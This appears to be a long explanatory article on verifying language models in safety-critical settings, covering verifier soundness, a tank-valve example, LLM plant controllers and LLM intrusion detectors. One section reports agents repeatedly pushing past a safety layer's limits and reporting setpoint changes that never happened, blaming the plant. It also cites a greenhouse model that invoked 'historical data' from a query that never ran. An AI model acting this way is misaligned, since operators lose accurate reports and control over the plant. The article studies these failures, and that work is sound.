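# Verifying the behaviour of language models in safety-critical applications

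## What is being verified, and what a guarantee can say

Verifying a language model means showing that the model, or a system that contains it, meets an exact statement of what it must always do or never do. Verification matters most in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can cause death, injury, serious damage or the loss of an essential service. Engineers and scientists have proposed language models for such applications as running physical plants, detecting intruders on computer networks and interpreting genomes. Some of these models are trained on prose and others on network traffic or DNA, but all are the same kind of mathematical object, and much the same verification methods apply to them.

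Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass safety certification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in comparable uses should meet standards at least as strict, and cites bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade; better theory later brought failures below 0.4 percent a decade. An extra difficulty with language models is that a person can prove one thing about a model and leave listeners believing something else.

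### From tokens to a random output

A language model works on tokens, the units into which a program called a tokenizer splits its input. Every token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary $V$. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define the model as a function

$$M: V^C \to \Delta(V),$$

which takes a sequence of $C$ tokens and returns a probability for each token in $V$ as the next one. As a piece of mathematics this function involves no chance: the same sequence always gives the same probabilities.

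Chance enters with autoregressive generation, the loop that turns next-token probabilities into a whole output. Software runs the model on the input sequence (the prompt), draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the extended sequence. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the text, or at a maximum length $L$. The probability of one particular output $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

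$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} M(x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})[y_\ell].$$

The whole output is therefore a random variable, and two runs on the same prompt can produce different outputs. A setting called temperature affects how much they differ by sharpening or flattening the probabilities before each draw. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling from the same model with the same prompt produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

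Nothing in the definition requires words.

- A plant state can become a sentence: Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, gave a model the current, outside and target temperatures of a small greenhouse in plain English, and the model returned settings for the heater and fan.
- A network flow, the exchange of packets between two machines, can become a line of text such as "Duration=0.0000, Protocol=0", as in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026); Sharma (2026), in *PLM-NIDS*, instead turns each packet into nine tokens for its direction, length, timing and so on.
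- A stretch of DNA is already a string over the letters A, C, G and T, and a tokenizer can take single letters or, as in *HGDNA* (2026), overlapping groups of six.

### Hazards, specifications and certificates

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident under worst-case environmental conditions, such as an overfilled tank or an undetected intruder. A wrong token is not a hazard by itself, but it can contribute to one, for example by causing a valve to move.

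A specification states exactly what the model or system must always or never do. Verification shows that the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. NASA's guidance for systems engineers describes this as the difference between building the product right and building the right product. A system can pass verification and fail validation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones are usually well-formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof that the system meets the translated requirements may give false assurance.

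Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and recording what happens. NASA accepts it as one way to verify a product, alongside analysis, inspection and demonstration, and notes that it produces data at discrete points. Such data is often enough for a steel beam, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Test results for a language model can't be extended to untested inputs in the same way, because two prompts that differ in a single digit may get opposite outputs.

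A benchmark evaluation tests a model on a standard set of inputs and scores the results. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, class benchmarks as "falsification and evaluation", methods that find failures and describe them statistically without checking every case. They reserve verification, which is more demanding, for models that have passed those tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that benchmark items also turn up in training data, which inflates scores. Even a score of 99.9 percent describes performance only on the benchmark's items, unless we assume that the inputs met in use resemble them.

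Here, a verifier is an algorithm that takes a model and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, and one that always returned "true" would be complete but dangerous. Safety work usually puts soundness first, because a sound but incomplete verifier will at worst hold back a good model.

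But a verifier is sound only with respect to the object it analyses. Current verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so the order in which it adds terms can change the result. In double precision, rounding downwards, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes to 0 and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depended on such details of the machine, and when deployed, these networks produced outputs outside the bounds given by every verifier they tried.

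A certificate is a checked statement that a property holds for a stated set of inputs, sometimes with a stated statistical confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for guarantees that a system meets its specification and for guarantees that it does so with a known probability. A good certificate includes the conditions under which it holds. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's exact weights, the prompts studied, temperature 1, a maximum output length, and an oracle, the program that decides whether an output counts as bad. If an operator changes the temperature, the certificate no longer applies.

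### Four claims about one valve

As an example, a language model controls the inlet valve of a tank. Once a minute, a program inserts the level sensor's reading, to one decimal place, into a fixed prompt, and the model outputs one word, "open" or "closed". "Open" is wrong at any reading of 90 percent or more. An open inlet raises the level by eight percentage points a minute, so one wrong output above 92 percent overflows the tank. In last year's log, when human operators ran the valve, one reading in ten was 90 percent or higher, and one in two thousand was above 92 percent. A claim that the model is "verified safe" could mean any of four things.

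It could mean that the decision is the same for every input in a set: for all readings from 92.5 to 93.5, the model's most probable output is the same word. When the set consists of everything within a given distance of one example, this property has the name local robustness. In the notation of Szász and colleagues, with $x^*$ the example, $y^*$ its class and $f(x)_i$ the network's score for class $i$, the claim is

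$$\forall x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \epsilon: \quad f(x)_{y^*} = \max_i f(x)_i.$$

There is no probability in this formula. Nor does it require $y^*$ to be the right answer.

A guarantee could mean that the model's probability of giving a bad output to one fixed prompt is at most $p$. Nazeri and colleagues write $H = 1$ when the oracle labels the output bad, and look for bounds on $\Pr[H = 1]$, where the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. In the valve example, a guarantee with $p = 0.001$ would mean that at a reading of 93.0, the model outputs "open" at most once in a thousand draws on average.

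The claim could instead be that the failure rate over a population of inputs is at most $p$. In the valve example, it could say that if the model ran on every reading in the log, at most one output in a thousand would be wrong. The evidence is usually a sample, so the claim carries a confidence bound, an upper limit that is at least as high as the true rate with a chosen probability. Even then, "failure rate" is ambiguous. One model might fail every time on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt. Averaged over prompts and sampled outputs, both have a failure rate of 1 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues instead measure the share of prompts on which a bad output has a probability above 10 percent, which is 1 percent for the first model and zero for the second.

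Finally, it could mean that the system around the model never enters a hazardous state, such as the tank level exceeding 100 percent. Verifying this also requires a mathematical description of how the model's outputs affect its surroundings, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model. Without one, they argue, a verifier can establish only relations between inputs and outputs, while people generally care about outcomes.

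One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. In the table, "right" means that a wrong output is extremely unlikely. The float switch is a mechanical device that shuts the inlet at 97 percent, whatever the model outputs.

| Situation | Same decision from 92.5 to 93.5 | "Open" at 93.0 at most 1 time in 1,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 wrong over the log | Level never above 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
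| Model outputs "open" at every reading above 92, and is right below that | true | false | true | false |
| "Closed" has probability 0.97 at every reading from 90 up; float switch fitted | true | false | false | true |
| Model outputs "open" at 93.1 and is right everywhere else | false | true | true | false |
| Model is right at every reading, but the sensor sticks at 60 while the tank fills | true | true | true | false |
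| Model is right at 93.0 and outputs "open" at every other reading; float switch fitted | false | true | false | true |

No claim implies another, because for each pair, one row has the first true and the second false, and another row has the reverse. The stuck sensor is probably the case to remember, because the tank overflows even though the model receives "60" and correctly outputs "open".

The population claim is also weak here because the model's own decisions can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used in a test and the data encountered in use. Human operators seldom let the tank pass 92 percent. A model that opens the valve at 89 percent sends the level to 97, where the log has hardly any readings. At one reading a minute, an error rate of one in a thousand also permits about 525 wrong settings a year, and whether that is tolerable depends on what each wrong setting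 can do.

A sampled model alone cannot justify the word "never" in the system claim, because the usual final step of its calculation gives every token a probability above zero. In the table, the float switch justifies it. A runtime gate, a component outside the model that checks each proposed action, can do a similar job in software. Either way, the claim is only as reliable as the world model behind it, which here includes the assumption that the switch works. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step a minute and $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guaranteed probability over a year is only about 59 percent.

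### Why nobody can check every input

For the valve, exhaustive checking is possible. A reading from 0.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1 gives 1,001 prompts, and a program with access to the model's probabilities could check them all. If the prompt contained the last ten readings, as a sensible controller's might, there would be about $10^{30}$ prompts to check.

A vocabulary $V$ allows $|V|^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens. Sharma's intrusion detector has a small vocabulary of 227 tokens and reads at most 1,154 tokens per flow, which on a naive count allows about $10^{2719}$ inputs. Most of these are malformed, because the tokens must come in a fixed order within each packet. Counting only the values that each position can take leaves roughly 3.2 billion distinct packets, and up to $10^{1217}$ flows of the full 128 packets. There are about $10^{19}$ flows of just two packets, and checking them all at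 a million per second would take about 330,000 years.

DNA is similar. In *HGDNA*, neighbouring six-letter tokens share five letters, so only four of the 4,096 possible tokens can follow any given token. That cuts the number of valid sequences of $n$ tokens from $4096^n$ to $4^{n+5}$, which is still about $10^{605}$ at a thousand tokens. The number of possible outputs also grows exponentially with length. For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues count on the order of $|V|^L$ outputs of length $L$.

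Agarwal and colleagues state that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, seeing only its outputs, may in the worst case need a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. To see why, suppose a verifier queries a model on every input except one, $w$, finds no violation, and returns "true". A second model could match the first everywhere except at $w$, where it violates the property. The verifier would make the same queries, receive the same answers and again return "true", this time falsely, so it is not sound. To be sound using only the outputs, it would have to query $w$ as well, and the same argument applies to every other input.

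The argument depends on the verifier knowing only the model's outputs and on the claim covering every input. A verifier that reads the weights can sometimes rule out a violation at $w$ without running the model there. A statistical method can leave $w$ unexamined if a small probability of failure is acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues favour restricting the inputs to a set structured enough for a finite description to cover all of it, as the valve's fixed prompt did with its single reading.

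## Language models in control: why they are proposed and how they fail

Engineers propose language models for plants where the control rule is hard to write. The tank valve did not need one, because a rule that closes the inlet at 90 percent does the same job and an engineer can check it in a minute.

Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which compare a measurement, such as a temperature, with its target value, the setpoint. They compute their output from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Three gains set the weights of these terms, and an engineer has to tune them for the plant. Model predictive control instead simulates candidate actions on a mathematical model of the plant and picks the best one within stated limits, but someone has to build that model first.

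### What a language model offers

Rasheed and colleagues argue that engineers must return to modelling and tuning whenever a sensor is added, equipment ages or the objective changes, and that the finished controller makes no use of the logs, manuals and standards that accumulate. Engineers can give a language model its objective in words. In their greenhouse, the researchers changed the priority from matching the temperature to limiting fan use by rewriting part of the prompt, and fan use fell in every variant they tested. With model predictive control, the same change would have required redesigning a cost function.

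Another argument for using language models is that they might handle faults that nobody planned for. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, note that human operators also handle rare faults badly, because they have little practice and must act quickly amid a flood of alarms. To test whether language models could plan a recovery, they described a plant as a finite state machine, a list of operating states and the permitted moves between them, and asked for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. A checker examined each proposed route and sent back any with a forbidden move, up to five times. On machines with 4 to 25 states, GPT-4o always ended with a valid route, and its first proposal was valid in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the machine's size. A Llama model with about three billion parameters succeeded on only 30 percent of the largest machines,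 even with the retries.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An ordinary graph-search algorithm solves the same puzzle perfectly, and the machines were random graphs unrelated to real plant faults. An unforeseen fault would not be on the list of states.

The evidence on manuals and logs is better. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) built nine tasks from the records of a real air-handling plant of the kind that supplies industrial dry rooms. Each task had a tempting wrong reading of the data. Given only the names and units of the sensors, four open-weight models avoided the tempting error in 60.5 percent of trials. With a description of the plant in the prompt, about 45,000 characters long, they avoided it in 80.2 percent, though with so few tasks the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 3 to 38 percentage points. Most of the gain came on tasks whose answer the description stated.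 When the models had to use a search tool to get the records instead, they called it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. A plant's records therefore help if someone puts the right parts into the prompt, and choosing those parts is a kind of tuning.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) presents language models as additions to control engineering rather than replacements for it. Many of the uses it lists, such as cleaning data and drafting simulation code, never act on a running plant. How much harm a wrong output can do depends mostly on where it enters the control loop.

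### Three roles in the control loop

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) sorts published systems by the model's role and examines which guarantees still hold in each role.

At design time, the model writes controller code, gains or a plan, and engineers check the result with conventional methods before the plant runs. All the classical proofs of stability and safety remain available because the language model is not used during operation. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), language models proposed PID gains for 200 simulated processes with delays. They ended with acceptable gains in 75 to 89 percent of the simpler cases and 77 to 79 percent of the more complex ones. Bad gains do little harm at this stage, since a simulation rejects them before they reach any equipment. However, the simulations left out actuator limits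 and measurement noise, so even the accepted gains would need further checks. Plans written in advance can be flexible and still lack the event-driven control needed to respond to changes on a running production line, according to *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026).

In supervision, a conventional controller runs the plant and the language model changes its setpoints, limits or gains every few seconds or minutes. In direct control, the model's outputs are the commands to heaters, valves or rods, as with "open" and "closed" in the tank. Du and Chan find only weak, empirical guarantees for direct control unless a runtime gate, such as a safety filter, stands between the model and the plant. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence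 in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and their counterparts in six other countries, states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" (quoted in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*).

Supervision is the interesting case for verification, because part of a guarantee may survive. In slightly simplified form, Du and Chan write the supervised controller as

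$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\, \theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}.$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the plant, $u(t)$ is the command to the actuators, $\kappa$ is the conventional controller, and $\theta(t_k)$ is the group of settings from the latest call to the language model, made at time $t_k$. The controller may run a thousand times a second, but $\theta$ stays fixed until the next call.

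Suppose the model returns $\theta^* + \delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal setting and $\delta$ is the model's error. If the controller's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the settings, the command to the actuators is off by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. Input-to-state stability means that a bounded error in the command causes only a bounded departure from the intended state. So if the plant and its conventional controller have this property and $\delta$ is bounded, the supervised plant stays within a bounded distance of its intended state.

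The bound on $\delta$ is weak. Du and Chan assume only that the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ is at most some function $\beta(\epsilon)$, which may fall slowly, so large errors could be fairly common. They call the argument a design template rather than a theorem, and they describe the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Even a bounded departure can be too large. For example, a tank whose level stays within 15 percentage points of a 90% setpoint can still overflow.

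Researchers check the settings a model proposes and let it try again if they fail. *From Detection to Action* (2026) applied this to a simulated chemical reactor vessel. After a fault, a language model proposed new setpoints for temperature, level and inflow, and a program tested them against safety constraints. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini reached safe setpoints in all ten runs, but it needed about two retries on average. Without the check, many of its first proposals would have broken a constraint in the vessel.

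### Direct control and delay

Rasheed and colleagues used GPT-4o to control a small greenhouse, an acrylic box about half a metre across with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. One version of the controller worked from the prompt alone, another could query a database of earlier runs, and others could test settings on a predictive model before applying them. All of them followed the target temperature. The database version and one of the prediction-assisted versions had the lowest average error, with a prompt-only version close behind. When the prompt discouraged use of the fan, the prediction-assisted versions adapted most, but they then tracked falling targets worse because the fan was the main means of cooling. No version was best at both accuracy and economy.

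This shows that a general-purpose model can regulate a small, slow plant without tuning, but not that it does so better than the usual methods. Vyas and Mercangöz compared GPT-3.5 with a PID controller at holding the average temperature on a laboratory rig with two small heaters. A fan blew constantly on one of the heaters. GPT-3.5 had a mean error of 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for the PID controller. On a simulated copy of the rig that paused to allow for the model's delays, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees, so the PID controller was about three times as accurate.

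Some of the error came from incorrect physics in the models' written calculations, which gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, or left out heat losses. In one comparison, a model predicted a temperature 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, when the heater had actually warmed by about half a degree.

The delays on the physical rig may matter more for safety. Over 53 decisions, GPT-3.5 and its checks took an average of 34 seconds per decision and 73 seconds at worst. The heaters kept running on the old command in the meantime, so new readings no longer matched the ones the model had started from. That caused more rejected proposals and retries, which lengthened the delay.

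The tank shows why the average delay is the wrong figure to use. Suppose the level is 91 percent and rising by eight percentage points a minute, and the model correctly answers "closed". After a 34-second delay, the valve closes at about 95.5 percent. After a 73-second delay, the calculated level is about 100.7 percent, so the tank has already overflowed. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) calls for measurements of jitter, the variation in delay, and of the slowest responses on the hardware that will run the model. A call to the model can also fail outright. Du and Chan model this as a lost message that leaves the previous setting in force, so this tank's inlet would stay open.

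The content of the answer also varies between calls. Joo and Kim gave their largest model the same diagnosis task and plant description five times, and it avoided the tempting error in four. An engineer who replays an incident on a PID controller from the same starting state gets the same command. With a sampled model, one successful test shows only that the right command is possible, and engineers have to repeat the test many times to estimate how probable that command is. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but rounding differences between machines can still change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable.

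### Blocked commands and false reports on a working plant

Joo and Kim also let language models change setpoints on their plant while it was running. The models had a supervisory role, and the plant's own industrial controller kept running the equipment. In eight runs the task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber into a target band, and in six it was to raise the chamber's temperature. A software safety layer checked every command against a list of permitted setpoints, an allowed range, and limits on the size of each change and on the total change.

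The controlled variable reached its target band in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, the chamber started unusually warm, and it is unclear whether the target could be reached. The safety layer blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step.

The researchers permitted one setpoint per run and deliberately did not tell the agents which one, so the agents had to learn it from the refusals. Eleven of the fifteen forbidden commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. The 41 percent figure therefore should not be read as the share of commands that were dangerous. The cases in which an agent had already met a limit are more worrying. In one temperature run, the agent had used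 up its allowance of total change and kept asking for more until five refusals in a row ended the run. Similarly, on the heater rig of Vyas and Mercangöz, a check on the power values sent GPT-3.5's proposals back 20 times. Stating a limit to a language model, in the prompt or in an error message, makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

The agents described their own work less well than they controlled the plant. Joo and Kim checked each factual claim in the agents' responses against the evidence available in that turn. For the open-weight model GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 percent of the claims in a run were unsupported. For gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant's data in every turn, the share was 4 to 19 percent. An unsupported claim isn't always false. Also, gpt-5.6-sol was one of the two language models that scored the claims, although the two scorers agreed closely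 from run to run.

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In the worst case, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but described five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice the data showed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times the agent attributed the discrepancy to the plant, which would have led an operator relying on its messages to look for a broken actuator.

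In a smaller example, from the greenhouse, Rasheed and colleagues asked the model to raise the box from 28.4 to 31.0 degrees and to consult a database of earlier runs. The query for the temperature records never ran, but the model set the heater to 75 percent, turned the fan on and cited "historical data". The air outside was at 22.6 degrees, so the fan was working against the heater. The researchers caught the unsupported citation because they logged each query and its result next to the model's explanation. They suggest a rule that blocks any action for which the database returned nothing. Joo and Kim conclude more generally that the record of what happened should come from the safety layer's log and never from the agent.

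### Large errors behind a good average

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 360-million-parameter language model to move the control rods of a simulated nuclear reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers the power. The model receives the present power and a target power, and outputs a position, a start time and a speed for each of two groups of rods, called banks. The simulator carries out the whole manoeuvre and reports the final power. The model gets no readings during the manoeuvre and cannot correct itself, so this tests single commands rather than continuous feedback.

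The researchers trained versions on different amounts of simulated data and ran each one 2,000 times.

| Training examples | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% | Runs off by more than 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

Increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to 100,000 eliminated severe errors in the test. For comparison, a simple proportional rule with six tuned gains came within 5 percent of the target in 75.8 percent of runs. Lee and colleagues did not test stronger conventional methods, such as model predictive control, or claim to beat them.

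The largest version had a mean error of 0.61 percent, but 53 of its 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5 percent. When the model moved both banks at the same time, it succeeded in only 23 of 75 runs. It succeeded in every run that requested a medium or large change, but in only 86 percent of those that requested a change below 10 percent. A reactor that made mostly small adjustments would therefore have a miss rate of about 14 percent, compared with 2.6 percent across all runs. The paper also reports the worst errors inconsistently. It gives a worst case of under 2 percent in one place and a 99th percentile of 7.22 percent in another, and the 53 misses rule out the lower figure.

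The zero in the last column is also uncertain. If 2,000 independent runs contain no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to the test conditions, in which the rods always started from the same positions. Lee and colleagues trained another version on 100,000 examples split between those positions and a mirrored arrangement. Of the runs that started from the mirrored positions, about 1.8 percent were off by more than 10 percent, and the largest error was 21.2 percent. Some of this error arises because one bank has a stronger effect than the other in the simulated reactor, but a real controller would have to handle that as well.

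Lee and colleagues accept most of this. They regard their results as evidence of reliability on the simulated cases they sampled, and state that safety in a real plant would also require evidence about sensor faults, degraded actuators and conditions outside the training data. Running more samples of the same kind would not provide that evidence. Model checking the policy would not provide it either, unless the mathematical model of the plant included those faults.

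Two models with similar average failure rates can also fail in different situations. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in simulated nuclear control rooms staffed by teams of language-model agents. Depending on which model ran the team, between 8.7 and 12.1 percent of attack sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function. A third of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. An operator who replaced one of these models with another would see nearly the same failure rate, but most of what they had learned about when the system fails would no longer apply.

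## Language models in intrusion detection: why they are proposed and how they fail

An intrusion detector monitors activity on a network or computer and raises an alarm when that activity resembles an attack. Its errors cause harm less directly than a controller's. When it misses an attack, the intruder remains in the system, and false alarms take up time that analysts need for finding real attacks.

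The oldest kind of intrusion detector, which includes the 1998 program Snort, compares traffic with signatures, which are rules that describe known attacks. Feng and Sakurai (2025) report in *Network Intrusion Detection* that signatures work well on known attacks but cannot catch new ones and need constant updating. Other detectors learn from records that people have labelled as attacks or benign traffic.

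Many detectors work on flow records, which summarise each network flow in a few dozen named fields. To give a record to a language model, a program writes out the field names and values as text. One record in Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), *eX-NIDS*, contains "IN_BYTES: 1247, IN_PKTS: 11, OUT_BYTES: 2406", meaning that 1,247 bytes went one way in 11 packets and 2,406 bytes came back. A prompt made up of a short instruction and such a record averages 461 tokens.

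### Detecting attacks and explaining alarms

One reason to use a language model is that it may need fewer labelled examples. *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection* (Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models with other methods on traffic from smart-home devices. According to the summary in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026), the language models came close to their best performance with 10,000 examples per class, while other neural networks needed considerably more. The most accurate method was still XGBoost, a conventional method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

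Language models are also proposed because logs come in many formats. A conventional detector needs a fixed set of columns. Language models can read many kinds of record and connect evidence across them, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insider threats.

Analysts also want to know why a detector raised an alarm. The usual tools give each feature an importance score, which takes some knowledge of machine learning to interpret. A language model can explain an alarm in plain English and include outside facts, such as an address's history of attacks.

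A single model may not offer all of these advantages. The survey *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) treats detecting and explaining as separate roles. To build a detector, researchers usually replace the part of the model that produces text with one that outputs only "attack" or "benign". Houssel and colleagues point out that the model can then no longer explain anything. Models that keep their text output can explain, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 both did poorly as detectors when *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (Houssel and Layeghy, 2024) tested them without fine-tuning.

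In the explaining role, the language model interprets alarms raised by another detector. Houssel and colleagues had two experts check explanations of 50 malicious flows, and an explanation counted as correct only if every argument in it held. Given only the flow record, GPT-4 explained 40 percent of the flows correctly and Llama 3 explained 26 percent. Llama 3, for instance, called source port 54611 unusual, although ordinary software routinely picks such ports. When a program added field definitions, protocol names and the history of the addresses to the prompt, GPT-4's figure rose to 80 percent and Llama 3's to 36 percent.

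Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the model is prompted to explain why a detector flagged the flow as malicious, so it may well produce a plausible reason even when the alarm is false. The experts checked no explanations of false alarms, although false alarms can make up most of the alerts an analyst sees.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one flow in 10,000 is part of an attack. A detector catches 99 percent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that it raises an alarm on 1 percent of benign flows. A million flows then include 100 attacks, of which 99 cause alarms, and 999,900 benign flows, of which 9,999 cause alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

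$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098.$$

Catching every attack would add just one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, roughly the share of attacks in the traffic.

Axelsson (1999) introduced the argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive test means, and Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that had the same three numbers. He considered a small computer site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every trace and raised a false alarm on one record in 100,000,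 about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one record in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and he expected that staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Axelsson presented the paper at a computer security conference that November and later published a journal version.

### A tie on one network and a collapse on another

In September 2026, Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with a fine-tuned language model on the network that supplied the training data, on a different network, and against altered attacks. They used flow records in the same format from two sources, one in Canberra and one at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, and drew equal numbers of attack and benign flows from each.

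The language model was RoBERTa, a small model trained to fill in hidden words in text rather than predict the next word. The researchers fine-tuned under 1 percent of its parameters. XGBoost received 29 features of each flow as numbers, while RoBERTa received the same features as text, along with their names.

The main score was F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real:

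$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed attacks.

| Test | Measure | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra only | F1 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Canadian only | F1 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Train on Canberra, test on Canadian | F1 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| | Attacks caught | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| | False positive rate | 27.5% | 77.6% |
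| | Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.548 |
| Train on Canadian, test on Canberra | F1 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| | Attacks caught | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Canberra only, attacks altered at strength 0.2 | F1 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| Canberra only, attacks altered at strength 0.5 | F1 | 0.772 | 0.945 |

On a single network, RoBERTa and XGBoost scored almost the same. Atif and Ali call this a statistical tie, but they trained RoBERTa only once per condition, so they could not measure how much its score varies between runs. XGBoost processed flows about 5,800 times faster.

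Even the scores above 0.99 look less impressive when attacks make up a realistic share of traffic. On the Canberra data, XGBoost raised false alarms on 0.57 percent of benign flows and RoBERTa on 0.81 percent. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, under 2 percent of either model's alarms would be for real attacks.

After training on the Canberra data, both models caught 87 percent of the attacks in the Canadian data, but RoBERTa also flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 benign flows. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 9,000 of its alarms would be real, which is hardly better than picking flows at random.

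RoBERTa's F1 of 0.658 was slightly below the 0.667 that a rule flagging every flow would get. That rule would catch all 50,000 attacks and raise 50,000 false alarms. F1 can make a useless detector look mediocre on this test because half the flows were attacks and the formula leaves out the benign flows that a detector correctly lets through. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign flows let through, shows the problem better. RoBERTa got 0.548, compared with 0.5 for either a coin toss or a rule that flags everything.

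Both models missed nearly every attack when they were trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Canberra data. Most of the Canadian attacks were floods of traffic or repeated login attempts, so the models may have learned to look for high volume and missed the Canberra attacks because many of them were quiet probes and exploits. Atif and Ali could not confirm this because they had not recorded which kinds of attack the models missed.

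### Features that gave the answer away

Data leakage means that data contains clues to the right answer that will be missing or misleading when the model is in use. The Canberra data contained such a clue in the time to live, a counter in each packet. The sending computer starts it at a fixed value, often 64 or 128 depending on the operating system, and each router lowers it by one. The people who built the dataset generated attacks and benign traffic on different machines, so a model could tell them apart by the counter without learning anything about attacks.

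Atif and Ali looked for other suspect features by testing how well each feature alone predicted the label. They then removed the suspect features in three stages and, at each stage, measured the performance of XGBoost trained on the Canberra data.

| Features removed | Features left | F1 on Canberra data | F1 on Canadian data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
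| Also three features of the connection settings | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

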